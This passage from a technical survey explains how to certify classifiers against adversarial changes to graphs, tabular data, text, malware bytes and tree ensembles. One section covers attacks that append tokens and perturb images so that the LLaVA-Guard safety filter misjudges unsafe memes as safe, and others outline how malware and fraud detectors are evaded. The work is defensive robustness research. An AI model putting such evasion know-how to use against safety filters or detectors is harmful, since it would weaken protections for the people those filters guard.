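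Lee and colleagues grouped outcomes by the number of replaced features in the whole input, which is slow for large inputs. For ImageNet, computing the threshold for one radius and one noise level took about four days. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) groups outcomes only by what happens to the features that the adversary changed, as in the tables above. For $r$ changes, this gives $r + 1$ groups if the features are yes/no and $2r + 1$ if they have more categories, however large the input. On ImageNet, this method took 2.5 milliseconds and gave the same certified accuracy, 54% for one changed colour value and 18% for seven.

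### Hiding features

A base model may find a missing value easier to handle than a false one. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, smooth a classifier by hiding random features instead of replacing them. Suppose each copy shows the base model $k$ of the $d$ features and marks the rest as missing. If the adversary changes $r$ features, a random selection misses all of them with probability

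$$\frac{\binom{d-r}{k}}{\binom{d}{k}}.$$

On selections that include none of the $r$ changed coordinates, $x$ and $x'$ are identical and receive the same vote. Only the remaining share of the votes, $\Delta = 1 - \binom{d-r}{k}/\binom{d}{k}$, can change. The decision is safe if $p_A - \Delta > \tfrac12$.

With 20 of 100 features visible, $\Delta$ is 0.20 for one change, 0.36 for two and 0.49 for three. Class A then needs 0.70, 0.86 and 0.99 of the votes. Four changes raise $\Delta$ to 0.60, and no share of the votes is large enough. Showing fewer features would allow a certificate to cover more changes, but the base model would have less information for each prediction.

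Levine and Feizi certified robustness to a median of 8 changed pixels on MNIST and 16 on ImageNet, compared with 4 and 1 for Lee and colleagues. Levine and Feizi's MNIST classifier lost about 2.3% in accuracy but withstood a median of 31 changed pixels under actual attacks, so the proof covers only part of its apparent robustness.

Bojchevski and colleagues classify this certificate as one that gives up tightness for speed. With two classes, however, the formula gives exactly the same result as greedy filling for this kind of noise. A copy that shows a changed feature can come from $x$ or $x'$ but not both, so the worst-case model assigns all such copies of $x$ to class A first, and A loses all their probability when the input changes to $x'$.

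Another method splits the features into fixed, separate sets. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2024), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of L_0 Adversarial Attacks*, train one submodel on each set and let the submodels vote, so changing a feature can alter at most one vote. If 12 of 15 submodels vote for A and 3 for B, A still leads by at least 8 to 7 after four changes, but a fifth could reverse the result. The same argument applies when an adversary corrupts a feature in the training data, since only one submodel is trained on that feature.

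The method was up to 3,000 times faster than earlier L0 defences. On two tabular datasets, it raised the median certificate from one feature to four for Weather and from one to three for Ames. Each submodel has to make a useful decision from its own features, so the method depends on several groups of features carrying similar information.

### Noise for data that is mostly zeros

Many discrete inputs are sparse, meaning nearly all their entries are 0. One example is a social network stored as a matrix, with a 1 for each pair of connected accounts and a 0 for every other pair. Another is a list that marks which words of a large vocabulary occur in a text.

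Flipping every entry at the same rate ruins such data. Bojchevski and colleagues give the example of Cora-ML, a network of 2,810 research papers linked by citations. Even a 1% flip rate would add about 79,000 random links, or 28 per paper, when the average paper has about 6. A rate that low also certifies only a very small number of changes.

They therefore use two noise rates, deleting a 1 with probability $p_-$ and turning a 0 into a 1 with probability $p_+$. In an example with $p_- = 0.6$ and $p_+ = 0.01$, the adversary deletes one entry.

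| Noisy value of the deleted entry | Share of copies of $x$ | Share of copies of $x'$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.025 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.65 |

Class A keeps at least $0.01 + 1.65\,(p_A - 0.4)$ of the votes, which is above one half when $p_A > 0.697$. If the adversary adds an entry instead, the same calculation gives a threshold of 0.825. Both thresholds are lower than the 0.944 for a uniform flip rate of 0.1, even though the noise used here changes only 1% of the zeros.

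The certificate also has separate radii for deletions and additions. This lets a defender who knows that the adversary can only add entries choose the noise for that case, which would not be possible if the certificate counted all changes together.

Bojchevski and colleagues tested this on Cora-ML with a graph neural network, a model that classifies each node of a graph using its features and those of nearby nodes. In Cora-ML, the nodes are papers, the classes are their topics, and the features mark which of 2,879 words occur in each abstract. The table gives the average number of word entries, anywhere in the graph, that the adversary can delete or add without changing a paper's predicted topic. Each certificate holds with 99% confidence.

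| Noise | Deletions certified | Additions certified |
|---|---|---|
| Flip every entry with probability 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Hide 80% of the entries | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| $p_- = 0.6$, $p_+ = 0.01$ | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| $p_- = 0.8$, $p_+ = 0.01$ | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| $p_- = 0.8$, $p_+ = 0$ | 18.66 | 2.14 |

In the first two rows, Bojchevski and colleagues used the strongest noise that left the network reasonably accurate. Hiding shows no advantage over replacing here, unlike in Levine and Feizi's results on images.

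The last row shows a trade-off. If the noise never adds an entry, a copy of $x'$ can match a copy of $x$ only when the noise deletes everything the adversary added. This happens with probability $0.8^r$, which is 0.51 for three additions and 0.41 for four, so such noise cannot certify a fourth addition.

### Why graphs are harder

Altering a photograph affects only that photograph's classification. In a graph, the decision about one node depends on its neighbours, on their neighbours and possibly on the whole network, so an adversary may change the decision about a node without altering that node. The input to each decision is the entire matrix, which has nearly 8 million entries for Cora-ML. Under the grouping of Lee and colleagues, the number of groups could reach the square of that number.

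Smoothing uses only the final votes, so it does not require analyzing how influence spreads through the network. Bojchevski and colleagues could therefore certify any graph neural network against changes to links, features or both. Earlier certificates covered only a few architectures and one kind of change. Certifying all the test papers in Cora-ML took less than 25 minutes, mostly spent on sampling.

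The certificates for links were smaller than those for features, and added links were the hardest to certify. Most papers have few links, so a handful of new ones to papers on another topic can outweigh the real ones. Of the three architectures tested, the one that learns how much attention to give each neighbour was the most robust to changed features but the least robust to changed links. Bojchevski and colleagues conclude that none of the three is really robust, especially when links change. Their certificates are lower bounds on robustness, so some of the apparent weakness may come from the proof, which doesn't use the fact that neighbouring nodes often share a class.

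Certificates that allow many deletions are useful because an adversary can usually add links more easily than remove them, and the graph that reaches the classifier may already contain fake links. If the adversary's only change was to add up to ten links, a certificate for up to ten deletions covers the clean graph, because deleting the fake links recovers it. The classifier therefore makes the same decision as it would have made without the attack, although that decision may still be wrong.

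### Numbers and categories together

A table of payments contains both amounts and card types. Gaussian noise suits the amounts and random replacement suits the card types, but certifying each separately is not enough. Each certificate holds only if the other feature stays the same, and an adversary can change both.

Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, derive a joint certificate. They add the two kinds of noise independently, so the likelihood ratio of a noisy copy is the ratio for its categories multiplied by the ratio for its numbers. The worst base model gives A to every copy whose product is at most some threshold $t$. Let $\gamma(z)$ be the ratio for the noisy categories $z$, and let the adversary change the numbers by a Euclidean distance $r$. The threshold $t$ is the solution of

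$$\sum_z P_x(z)\,\Phi(c_z) = p_A, \qquad c_z = \frac{r}{2\sigma} + \frac{\sigma}{r}\,\ln\frac{t}{\gamma(z)},$$

where $P_x(z)$ is the probability of $z$ given the original categories. After the attack, class A keeps at least

$$\sum_z P_{x'}(z)\,\Phi\!\left(c_z - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

The continuous noise breaks ties between outcomes, so no group has to be partly filled. Bisection can find $t$ because the first sum increases with $t$.

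Suppose the earlier classifier, which had 99% of the votes at $\sigma = 0.5$, also takes yes/no features that the noise flips with probability 0.1. If only the numerical features change, the certified radius is 1.16. If only yes/no features change, the certificate covers a change to any one of them. If one yes/no feature changes together with the numerical features, the joint formula gives a radius of 0.71 for the numerical features, not the 1.16 that a reader might wrongly infer from the two separate certificates.

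Applying the proofs one after the other is also sound. If one feature changes, A keeps at least 0.91 of the votes, and the Gaussian formula gives a radius of 0.67. The joint proof improves on this only slightly in this example.

Delattre and colleagues tried the method on Adult, a set of census records used to predict income. They scaled the numerical features to a standard deviation of 1. With no categories changed, certified accuracy was above 30% at a radius of 1.9. With two categories changed, no predictions were certified beyond a radius of 0.75.

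They describe this experiment as a sanity check, and it would be hard to justify as anything more, because the base model is a linear classifier and needs no smoothing. One can compute the exact radius without sampling by finding the replacement in each categorical field that lowers the score most, subtracting the two largest losses from the score, and dividing the result by the length of the numerical weight vector. Smoothing becomes useful when the base model is too complicated for such a calculation.

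### A filter for text and images

Delattre and colleagues used such a model in their main experiment: LLaVA-Guard, a large vision-language model that judges whether a combination of text and image is safe. They collected 400 memes whose text and picture LLaVA-Guard judged safe separately but unsafe together. The adversary could append a few tokens (words or parts of words) to the text and change the image by a limited Euclidean distance. The attack succeeded if LLaVA-Guard judged the altered pair safe.

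On a subset of 100 memes where at least one method could certify something, the joint method certified an average image radius of 3.76 with one added token, compared with 3.99 for smoothing only the image. It certified an average of 3.07 added tokens, compared with 3.26 for smoothing only the text. If the adversary could instead replace tokens anywhere in the text, the joint method's average fell to 0.33. Changing one or two words can often alter what a meme means.

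These radii are large because the filter judges a pair unsafe if more than 0.0046% of the votes are unsafe, or about one in 22,000, rather than requiring a majority. At $\sigma = 1$, an image with half its votes unsafe has a radius of 3.9 under this rule and zero under majority voting. The rule suits a filter that should rarely miss harmful content, but a harmless pair needs almost unanimous safe votes to pass. All 400 test memes were unsafe, so the certified figures don't measure false alarms.

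Delattre and colleagues also tried hiding parts of the text and image. With half of each visible, the average share of unsafe votes fell from 100% to 12%, because a copy often lacked one of the two pieces that together make the meme unsafe. This drop is good evidence that hiding works poorly on such inputs. They also report that none of the 100 memes could then be certified. But an average of 12% is far above 0.0046%, so this count must use a much higher threshold than the one for their own method, which makes the comparison unfair.

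Certification is also slow. The joint method took about 500 seconds per meme on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, compared with 156 seconds for the image alone. Nearly all of this time was spent running the model on 10,000 noisy copies.

### What a count of changes leaves out

An L0 certificate puts no limit on how far a changed feature moves. A certificate for one changed feature covers raising a payment from $200 to $201 or to $2 million. This is convenient for tables, where amounts, dates and card types have no common unit. But a single influential feature can prevent any certificate, even if the adversary could change it only slightly.

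Limiting only the number of changes also allows impossible inputs, such as loans whose instalment does not match their term. These can make the proof fail for a classifier that withstands every real attack. Conversely, a single action by the adversary can have side effects that count as several changes, so a certificate may cover fewer actions than its radius suggests.

These certificates count every change equally, whether it costs an attacker $5 or $40. Separate radii for additions and deletions capture one difference between changes, but a guarantee in money also requires the price of changing each feature. In a social network, a bot can follow thousands of accounts for almost nothing, while persuading one real person to follow it back may take weeks, but the certificate counts each follow as one added edge.

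## Certifying edits to text and program files

An L0 certificate compares two inputs position by position, which works for tables but not for sentences. Adding "get" before "free money now" shifts every original word one place to the right, so every position differs. The two texts also have different lengths, so a norm cannot measure the distance between them. Some researchers avoid the problem by allowing the adversary only to replace words with others from a fixed list. Others use edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other, which is 1 in this example.

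### Replacing words from a fixed list

Suppose a film review has 100 words, and the adversary can keep each word or replace it with one of four synonyms. Five choices for each word give $5^{100}$ possible reviews, or about $8 \times 10^{69}$, far too many to test one by one.

Suppose each of the 100 positions in a review can hold any of five words. Interval bounds cover all the combinations at once. A text classifier first turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. For each position, the verifier looks up the five possible embeddings and records the lowest and highest value of each number. These ranges form a box, and interval bound propagation carries the 100 boxes through the network as it would a box of pixel values. Building the boxes takes only 500 look-ups. In *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher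 (2025) credit this method to Jia and colleagues, who used it for synonyms in 2019. At the same time, Po-Sen Huang and colleagues applied it to typing errors that replace a character with its neighbour on the keyboard.

The boxes also contain points that match none of the listed words. Suppose the embeddings are (0.8, 0.3) for "good", (0.9, 0.1) for "great" and (0.5, 0.4) for "fine", and the classifier adds up all the numbers. The three words contribute 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9. The lowest corner of their box, (0.5, 0.1), is not one of the words and contributes only 0.6, which is 0.3 less than "fine". A gap of 0.3 at each of 100 positions would lower the bound on the score by 30.

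If any word could replace any other, the box at every position would span the whole vocabulary, and the boxes together would contain every text of that length. The method therefore needs short lists of allowed replacements. Po-Sen Huang's group built the box later in the network. They ran every text with a single replacement through the first layers, put a box around the results, and enlarged it to cover several replacements. When characters could be replaced only by neighbouring keys on the keyboard, this took at most 206 runs through those layers for a sentence from SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, and 722 for an item from AG-News, a set of news texts. Allowing any single-character insertion, deletion or substitution raises these maximums to 33,742 and 85,686.

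A certificate gives no protection against synonyms missing from the synonym list, so the list, like any perturbation set, must not leave any out. Including a wrong synonym, such as "penalty" for "fine" in the sense of "good", only makes certification harder.

### Boxes around whole sentences

safeNLP, one of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues list for VNN-COMP 2026, puts a single box around the embedding of a whole sentence. An encoder turns the sentence into one vector of fixed length, and a second network classifies the vector. The verifier examines only the second network, so sentence length no longer matters and ordinary verification tools work.

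One can easily check whether a particular sentence lies in the box by encoding it and comparing the resulting numbers with the box's bounds. Nobody has a practical way to list all the sentences in the box, and most of its points are not the embedding of any sentence. The certificate may not cover a paraphrase, because its embedding can fall outside the box, and may guarantee the same decision for a sentence with the opposite meaning whose embedding falls inside.

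A developer could make the box large enough to hold the embeddings of 50 known paraphrases. The certificate would then cover all 50, but running the classifier on each would give the same assurance with less computation. The certificate adds assurance only for untested sentences, and it does not establish how many of an adversary's sentences fall in the box. A guarantee about text would also need a proof that the encoder maps every allowed rewriting into the box. Likewise, a guarantee about program files would need a proof that the malware detector maps every allowed version of a file to a feature vector in the certified region.

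### Deleting words at random

Randomized smoothing can directly certify robustness within an edit distance. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) deletes each token of the input, such as a word or byte, independently with probability $p$. Although the noise only deletes tokens, the certificate also covers insertions and substitutions.

Suppose the adversary substitutes $r$ words. With probability $p^r$, the noise deletes all $r$ of them. What remains comes from the unchanged words, so in this case the copies of the original text and of the altered text have the same distribution, and the base model votes the same way on both. In the remaining cases, which have probability $1 - p^r$, every vote for class A may turn against it. If A starts with a share $p_A$ of the votes, it therefore keeps at least

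$$p_A - (1 - p^r).$$

With two classes, A still wins if this is above one half, so the proof certifies $r$ substitutions when

$$p^r > 1.5 - p_A.$$

For $p = 0.9$ and $p_A = 0.95$, the right-hand side is 0.55. Since $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ and $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$, the certified radius is 5.

If the adversary inserts $r$ words, the noise removes all of them with probability $p^r$, leaving an ordinary noisy copy of the original, on which A gets its usual share of the votes. If the adversary deletes $r$ words, the noise would have deleted the same words from the original with probability $p^r$, and the resulting copies look like noisy copies of the shortened text. At worst, all of the original's votes against A came from these copies.

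| The adversary may | Share of votes that A keeps | Largest certified $r$ in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Insert, delete and substitute | $p_A - 1 + p^r$ | 5 |
| Only insert | $p_A\, p^r$ | 6 |
| Only delete | $1 - (1 - p_A)/p^r$ | 21 |

Huang and colleagues prove that substitutions are the worst case for any mixture, which is why the first row uses the formula for substitutions.

The proof uses a simpler bound than the certificates for categorical features, and this bound is sound but loose. Those certificates rank noisy outcomes by likelihood ratio, but the ratios are too hard to compute here because the same short text can arise in several ways. For example, deleting either "very" from "very very good" leaves "very good", and the number of such coincidences grows rapidly with the length of the text.

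The deletion rate also limits the certified radius. Even when every copy votes for A, the condition is $p^r > 0.5$, which allows at most 6 edits at a deletion rate of 90%. A larger radius requires a higher deletion rate, which leaves fewer words in the base model's input.

### Adapting the rate to the length

Deleting 90% of the words leaves about 100 words of a 1,000-word review but only two of a 20-word one. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a higher deletion rate for longer texts, so that about the same number of words remains. For IMDB film reviews, it keeps about 23 words, with a minimum deletion rate of 90%. The rate for a 1,000-word review is then 97.7%, which raises the maximum number of substitutions that can be certified from 6 to 29.

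An adversary who adds or removes words now also changes the deletion rate. The same shortened text is then more likely to come from one input than from the other, by a ratio that depends on how many words remain. The proof fills the groups of outcomes greedily, starting with the worst, and repeats this for every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions that totals $r$. This calculation takes less than 5% of the running time.

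The tests used RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on four datasets: Yelp reviews with five possible ratings, IMDB reviews, emails from SpamAssassin, and LUN, a collection of reliable and unreliable news. The radii below are averages in words, with each misclassified text counted as zero. AdaptDel+ also tunes the number of remaining words for each range of text lengths.

| Dataset (average length) | Accuracy without smoothing | Fixed rate of 90%: accuracy, radius | AdaptDel: accuracy, radius | AdaptDel+: accuracy, radius |
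|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (134 words) | 69.25% | 58.57%, 0.75 | 56.98%, 0.99 | 56.22%, 0.77 |
| IMDB (231) | 93.48% | 88.26%, 2.35 | 87.99%, 2.86 | 88.06%, 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin (228) | 98.02% | 97.81%, 5.03 | 97.73%, 6.25 | 96.93%, 12.35 |
| LUN (270) | 99.16% | 98.20%, 4.94 | 97.88%, 5.65 | 95.09%, 10.69 |

AdaptDel improves on the fixed deletion rate by 14% to 32%. AdaptDel+ more than doubles the radius on two datasets, but much of this gain probably comes from deleting more words overall. Plain AdaptDel with a minimum rate of 95% reaches a radius of 11.58 on SpamAssassin, at 97.69% accuracy. The fixed-rate method's radius of 5.03 was close to its ceiling of 6, so a fixed rate of 95% would have been a fairer comparison.

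Huang and colleagues also report that the number of texts covered by a typical certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This increase corresponds to only about five more edits, because each additional edit multiplies the number of covered texts by a million or more.

AdaptDel took 2.1 to 4.1 seconds to certify one text on an A100 graphics processor, using 5,000 noisy copies. The certificates hold with 95% confidence, which is much weaker than the 99.9% usual for images.

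Attacks on 200 texts per dataset indicate how these radii compare with real evasions. On IMDB, TextFooler, which replaces important words with similar ones, lowered AdaptDel's accuracy from 86.0% to 48.5% and that of an adversarially trained network from 94.0% to 10.0%. Smoothing helps, but many successful attacks needed more than the two or three edits that a typical IMDB certificate covers. On SpamAssassin, TextFooler lowered AdaptDel's accuracy only from 96.0% to 94.0%. The attacks could query the classifier at most 3,000 times per text, so an attacker who makes more queries might do better.

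### Bounding the network itself

LipsLev, a method from Abad Rocamora and colleagues, extends Lipschitz networks to edit distance and requires no sampling. The certified radius is again the margin divided by a constant, $G$, which here is an upper bound on how much one character edit can change the margin.

Their network slides a window over the text, multiplies each character's embedding by the weights for its place in the window, applies a ReLU, and adds up the results over all positions. For one such layer they give the constant

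$$G = \|w_y - w_j\| \cdot \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{q} \|K_i\|\Big) \cdot M,$$

where $w_y$ and $w_j$ are the final weights of the two classes, $K_1, \dots, K_q$ are the weights for the $q$ places in the window, and $M$ is the length of the longest embedding or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater. During training they divide each layer by its own factor, which keeps $G$ at or below 1.

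The formula is correct for substitutions, because a substituted character appears in $q$ windows, once at each position, and changes each window's result by at most $M$ times the weight at that position. But it does not account for how an insertion or deletion also moves neighbouring characters to other positions in the window.

A small example contradicts the theorem. The window has ten places with weights $+1, -1, +1, -1$ and so on, and the embeddings of "x" and "y" are 1 and 0. In a long text "xyxyxy…", each "y" near the middle lies in ten windows. Five of them start with an "x" and score 5 each, and the other five score −5, which becomes zero, so the total is 25. After one such "y" is deleted, nine windows span the cut, and they score 4, 3, 2, 1 and five zeros, a total of 10. All other windows keep their scores, so one edit changes the sum by 15, while the formula allows 10. The theorem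 is therefore false for insertions and deletions at this window width, which the experiments used on three of the four datasets. This means LipsLev's certificates against such edits are not sound in general.

The reported results show no wrong certificates. For a single edit, Abad Rocamora and colleagues could also test every possible change, which gives the exact robust accuracy. For each dataset, the table shows the version of the network with the highest certified accuracy at one edit.

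| Dataset | Standard accuracy | Exact accuracy, 1 edit | LipsLev, 1 edit | LipsLev, 2 edits | Time per text, exhaustive test | Time per text, LipsLev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.80% | 62.07% | 38.80% | 13.93% | 29 s | 0.010 s |
| SST-2 | 69.69% | 45.22% | 18.69% | 1.83% | 2.3 s | 0.002 s |
| Fake-News (50 articles) | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 75.33% | 979 s | 0.014 s |
| IMDB | 74.57% | 67.43% | 31.37% | 5.90% | 130 s | 0.005 s |

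LipsLev's certified accuracy is below the exact figure in every row, as expected. At two edits there are too many variants to test, so there is no exact figure to compare against. LipsLev also trades accuracy for speed. In a separate experiment on SST-2, ordinary training of the same architecture reached up to 89.0% accuracy, while the Lipschitz versions reached at most 66.6%. On IMDB, the smoothed RoBERTa classifiers are about 13 points more accurate than LipsLev's network and certify whole words rather than single characters.

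### Certificates for program files

Malware detectors that read raw bytes face attackers who insert, move and overwrite parts of a file. RS-Del's main test was on MalConv, a neural network that reads a Windows program as one long sequence of bytes. The first two columns of numbers below come from this test on Sleipnir2, a collection of Windows programs. The last column gives the proof's upper limit, where $p^r$ falls to one half.

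| Deletion rate | Accuracy | Median certified radius (bytes) | Ceiling (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

Without smoothing, accuracy was 98.9%. MalConv can evidently classify most of these files correctly from one byte in 200. The median radius is at or just below the ceiling at every rate, so the votes are almost unanimous for at least half the files. A better base model would hardly increase the radius for those files. On VTFeed, a second set of programs, accuracy had already fallen to 86.9% at a deletion rate of 99%.

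Requiring fewer votes for a malware verdict is one way to exceed the ceiling. By changing the decision threshold, Huang and colleagues raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without losing accuracy. According to the formula, a radius that large requires flagging a file when only about 5% of the votes are for malware. Benign files then have smaller radii, but this matters little for evasion.

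At the 99.5% rate, 91% of the files are classified correctly and certified against any 128 byte edits. For a 10-kilobyte file, this covers more than $10^{606}$ variants. To show that 128 bytes is a meaningful amount, Huang and colleagues ran a commercial set of detection rules on a sample of programs and found that 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes. Editing those bytes would defeat most of the rules. But an attacker facing the smoothed classifier can make larger changes, and the median radius of 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of a file. When Huang and colleagues ran six published attacks without limiting the number of edits, four produced files well outside the certified distance. The smoothed classifier still had the lowest attack success rate for four of the six, so it was often robust beyond the certified distance.

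An instruction usually takes several bytes, so a certificate that counts edits in bytes covers few changes to the code. If a disassembler first recovers the instructions from the bytes, the noise can delete whole instructions instead. One edit in the certificate then covers any change within an instruction, but the guarantee depends on the disassembler also dividing the altered file into instructions correctly.

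Other certificates assume that the adversary changes only one part of the file. DRSM, by Saha and colleagues (2023), cuts the file into chunks of fixed size, classifies each separately and takes a majority vote. Suppose seven of eight chunks are classified as malicious. Overwriting a continuous block no longer than a chunk can affect at most two chunks, so at least five are still classified as malicious and the file's label does not change. But inserting a single byte at the start shifts all the bytes after it and may change every chunk. Huang and colleagues point out that many published attacks do not stay within one block.

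According to Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Gibert and colleagues (2023) certify against attacks that overwrite blocks of a file or append bytes to its end. Appending is a realistic attack because a program can ignore the extra bytes. But a guarantee limited to these two attacks does not cover an attacker inserting code in the middle.

### Certificates for extracted features

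Giri and colleagues certify 2,381 features that describe a program's structure, such as its imported libraries and the frequency of each byte value. They sort the features into groups of about 50. To make each noisy copy, they set 20% of the groups to zero and add Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.3$ to 10% of the remaining features. Decision trees classify 50 copies, and the vote result goes into the Gaussian formula $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$.

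That formula requires independent noise on every feature. Here, a given feature reaches the classifier unchanged in 72% of the copies. Take a tree that calls a file malicious if one feature is below 1.0005, and a file where that feature is 1. About 96% of the copies vote "malicious", and with 50 copies the formula gives a radius of about 0.2. Raising the feature by 0.001 turns all the unchanged copies to "benign", and the decision flips. The certificates are therefore not valid for this kind of noise. (The earlier proofs for hidden features and for mixed data show how to derive a correct one.)

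The attack Giri and colleagues used was also too weak to test their defence. They rewrote malicious programs with PyMetaEngine, a tool that replaces code with equivalent code. The unprotected classifier caught 99.80% of the rewritten files and 99.77% of the originals. Its detection rate fell only when they also added random noise to the features, and then ranged from 94.77% to 84.14%. The smoothed classifier caught at least 99.60% at every noise level, but they had trained it on similar noise, and an adversary would not choose changes at random.

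Another kind of feature certificate needs no limit on the number of changes. Huang and colleagues cite work by Incer Romeo and colleagues on classifiers with monotonic features, where raising a feature never lowers the malware score. An attacker who can only add content cannot evade such a classifier, however much they add. The code transplants of Pierazzi and colleagues removed nothing from the malicious apps, so a monotonic classifier could withstand attacks of that kind if their side effects also only raise features. However, such a classifier cannot treat any feature as evidence that a program is harmless.

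### Edits, meaning and function

In the RS-Del paper, Huang and colleagues note that "He loves cat" and "He hates cat" are each one word away from "He likes cat". If a sentiment classifier's prediction for "He likes cat" is certified against one changed word, the classifier must give all three sentences the same label, so at least one label is wrong. A paraphrase can also change nearly every word and keep the meaning. *AdaptDel* acknowledges that edit distance is only a syntactic stand-in for similarity of meaning.

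Programs show a similar mismatch between the number of bytes changed and the effect on behavior. One wrong byte can stop malware from running, while a tool that compresses or encrypts the file can change almost every byte and preserve what the program does. A certificate for 137 edits therefore covers a vast number of broken files but not the compressed or encrypted version that still works.

Huang and colleagues argue that edit distance roughly measures the attacker's effort, because many attacks make small local changes and need more rounds to make more of them. This is reasonable for such attacks, but software performs the rounds, so a thousand edits may take little more effort than a hundred. An attacker can also append a large block in a single step.

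## Certifying decision-tree models on tabular data

Account and payment data are usually stored in a table with fixed columns, so a certificate can compare two inputs feature by feature. The difficulty lies in the model. Many developers prefer decision trees for such data, and *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) cites studies in which they outperform neural networks. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) describes decision trees as common in finance.

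A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input, each comparing one feature with a threshold, such as whether the amount is below $450. The results lead to a leaf, which holds a score. An ensemble adds up the scores of many trees. A random forest trains each tree on its own random sample of the data, while boosting trains each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

The score of a tree stays constant until some feature crosses a threshold, and then it jumps. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives an attack no direction to follow, whether or not the model is robust. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, a boosted classifier built with XGBoost scored about 0.98 on a robustness index from 0 to 1 under ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs. Under Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, the index was about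 0.36.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, compared seven classifiers that tell handwritten 2s from 6s. The boosted trees and the random forest misclassified at most 0.25% of the test digits, but smaller changes could fool them than the other models under all four norms tested. Two of the other models were tested only with attacks, which don't find the exact smallest change that fools a model, so those two may be less robust than they looked.

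### Certifying a single tree

Suppose a detector flags a payment if its score is above zero. A fraudster wants to send $500 from an account opened 30 days ago. The amount can be anything from $400 to $600, and the payment can go out up to ten days earlier or later, so the account's age can be 20 to 40 days. The detector's first tree has three leaves:

| Leaf | Amount | Account age | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
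| A | below $450 | 35 days or more | −2 |
| B | below $450 | under 35 days | +1 |
| C | $450 or more | any | +2 |

Each leaf covers a box defined by one range per feature. To certify the tree, a verifier lists the leaves whose boxes overlap the perturbation set and checks their scores. The original payment reaches leaf C, but the fraudster can also reach leaf A by sending $449 five days later. If the detector consisted of this tree alone, it would release that payment.

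This check is sound and complete. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows that the check's running time grows linearly with the size of the tree. The check also gives the minimal adversarial cost, which is the distance to the nearest leaf with a different decision.

Single trees are easy to certify but often fragile. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) reports an L1 attack on many small trees for three datasets, two of them about credit. The attack lowered the accuracy of every tree but one by at least 60 percentage points.

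### A false alarm from two trees

Now add a second tree to the detector:

| Leaf | Amount | Account age | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | $100 to under $550 | any | +3 |
| E | $550 or more | under 25 days | −1 |
| F | $550 or more | 25 days or more | +1 |
| G | below $100 | any | −3 |

The original payment reaches leaves C and D, for a total of 5. The fraudster cannot reach leaf G, because the payment must be at least $400. The simplest bound adds the worst reachable leaf of each tree. These leaves are A and E, so the bound is $-2 - 1 = -3$, which suggests that the fraudster can get the payment released.

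But A requires an amount below $450 and E an amount of at least $550, so no payment reaches both. Only five combinations are possible:

| Leaves | Total score |
|---|---|
| A and D | +1 |
| B and D | +4 |
| C and D | +5 |
| C and E | +1 |
| C and F | +3 |

The lowest total is 1, so the detector flags every payment the fraudster can make. The simple bound is sound but loose because it can use a different payment amount for each tree. Interval bounds on neural networks lose precision in the same way.

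Checking every combination is impractical for hundreds of trees. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete by turning a 3-SAT formula into an ensemble with one small tree for each clause. If the formula has 13 clauses, the leaf for a violated clause scores −13 and all other leaves score 1. The total is 13 when every clause holds and at most −1 otherwise, so some input gets a positive total exactly when the formula can be satisfied. The corresponding construction for neural networks needed extra units to exclude fractional inputs, but trees don't need them because each question in a tree already turns a number into yes or no.

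### The integer program

To find the cheapest evasion, Kantchelian and colleagues write the ensemble as a mixed-integer linear program, a list of linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. In the example, $p_{450}$ is 1 if the amount is below $450 and 0 otherwise, and the other thresholds have variables of the same kind. Each leaf also has a variable, which is 1 if the payment reaches that leaf. These are the main constraints on the amount and the leaves:

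$$p_{100} \le p_{450} \le p_{550}$$

$$A + B = p_{450}, \qquad C = 1 - p_{450}, \qquad E + F = 1 - p_{550}, \qquad G = p_{100}$$

$$A + B + C = 1, \qquad D + E + F + G = 1$$

The top line says that an amount below $450 is also below $550. The others tie the leaves to the answers and allow one leaf per tree. Similar constraints cover the account's age. For an evasion, the total must not be positive:

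$$-2A + B + 2C + 3D - E + F - 3G \le 0.$$

The limits on the fraudster's amount force $p_{100} = 0$, which rules out G. Choosing A or B together with E or F would require $p_{450} = 1$ and $p_{550} = 0$, which violates the top line. The five remaining combinations all have positive totals. The program therefore has no solution, which proves the certificate. Without limits on the amount, the solver would minimise the size of the change and return an evasion, such as a payment just under $100.

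The program can measure changes to an example with any of the four common norms or with a separate weight for each changed feature. It can also include constraints on which examples are feasible. For a one-hot feature, an added equation ensures that exactly one entry is 1.

The drawback is that the solver can be slow. It had still not finished after a day on one ensemble of 1,000 trees that Kantchelian and colleagues had trained to resist attacks.

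### Grouping compatible leaves

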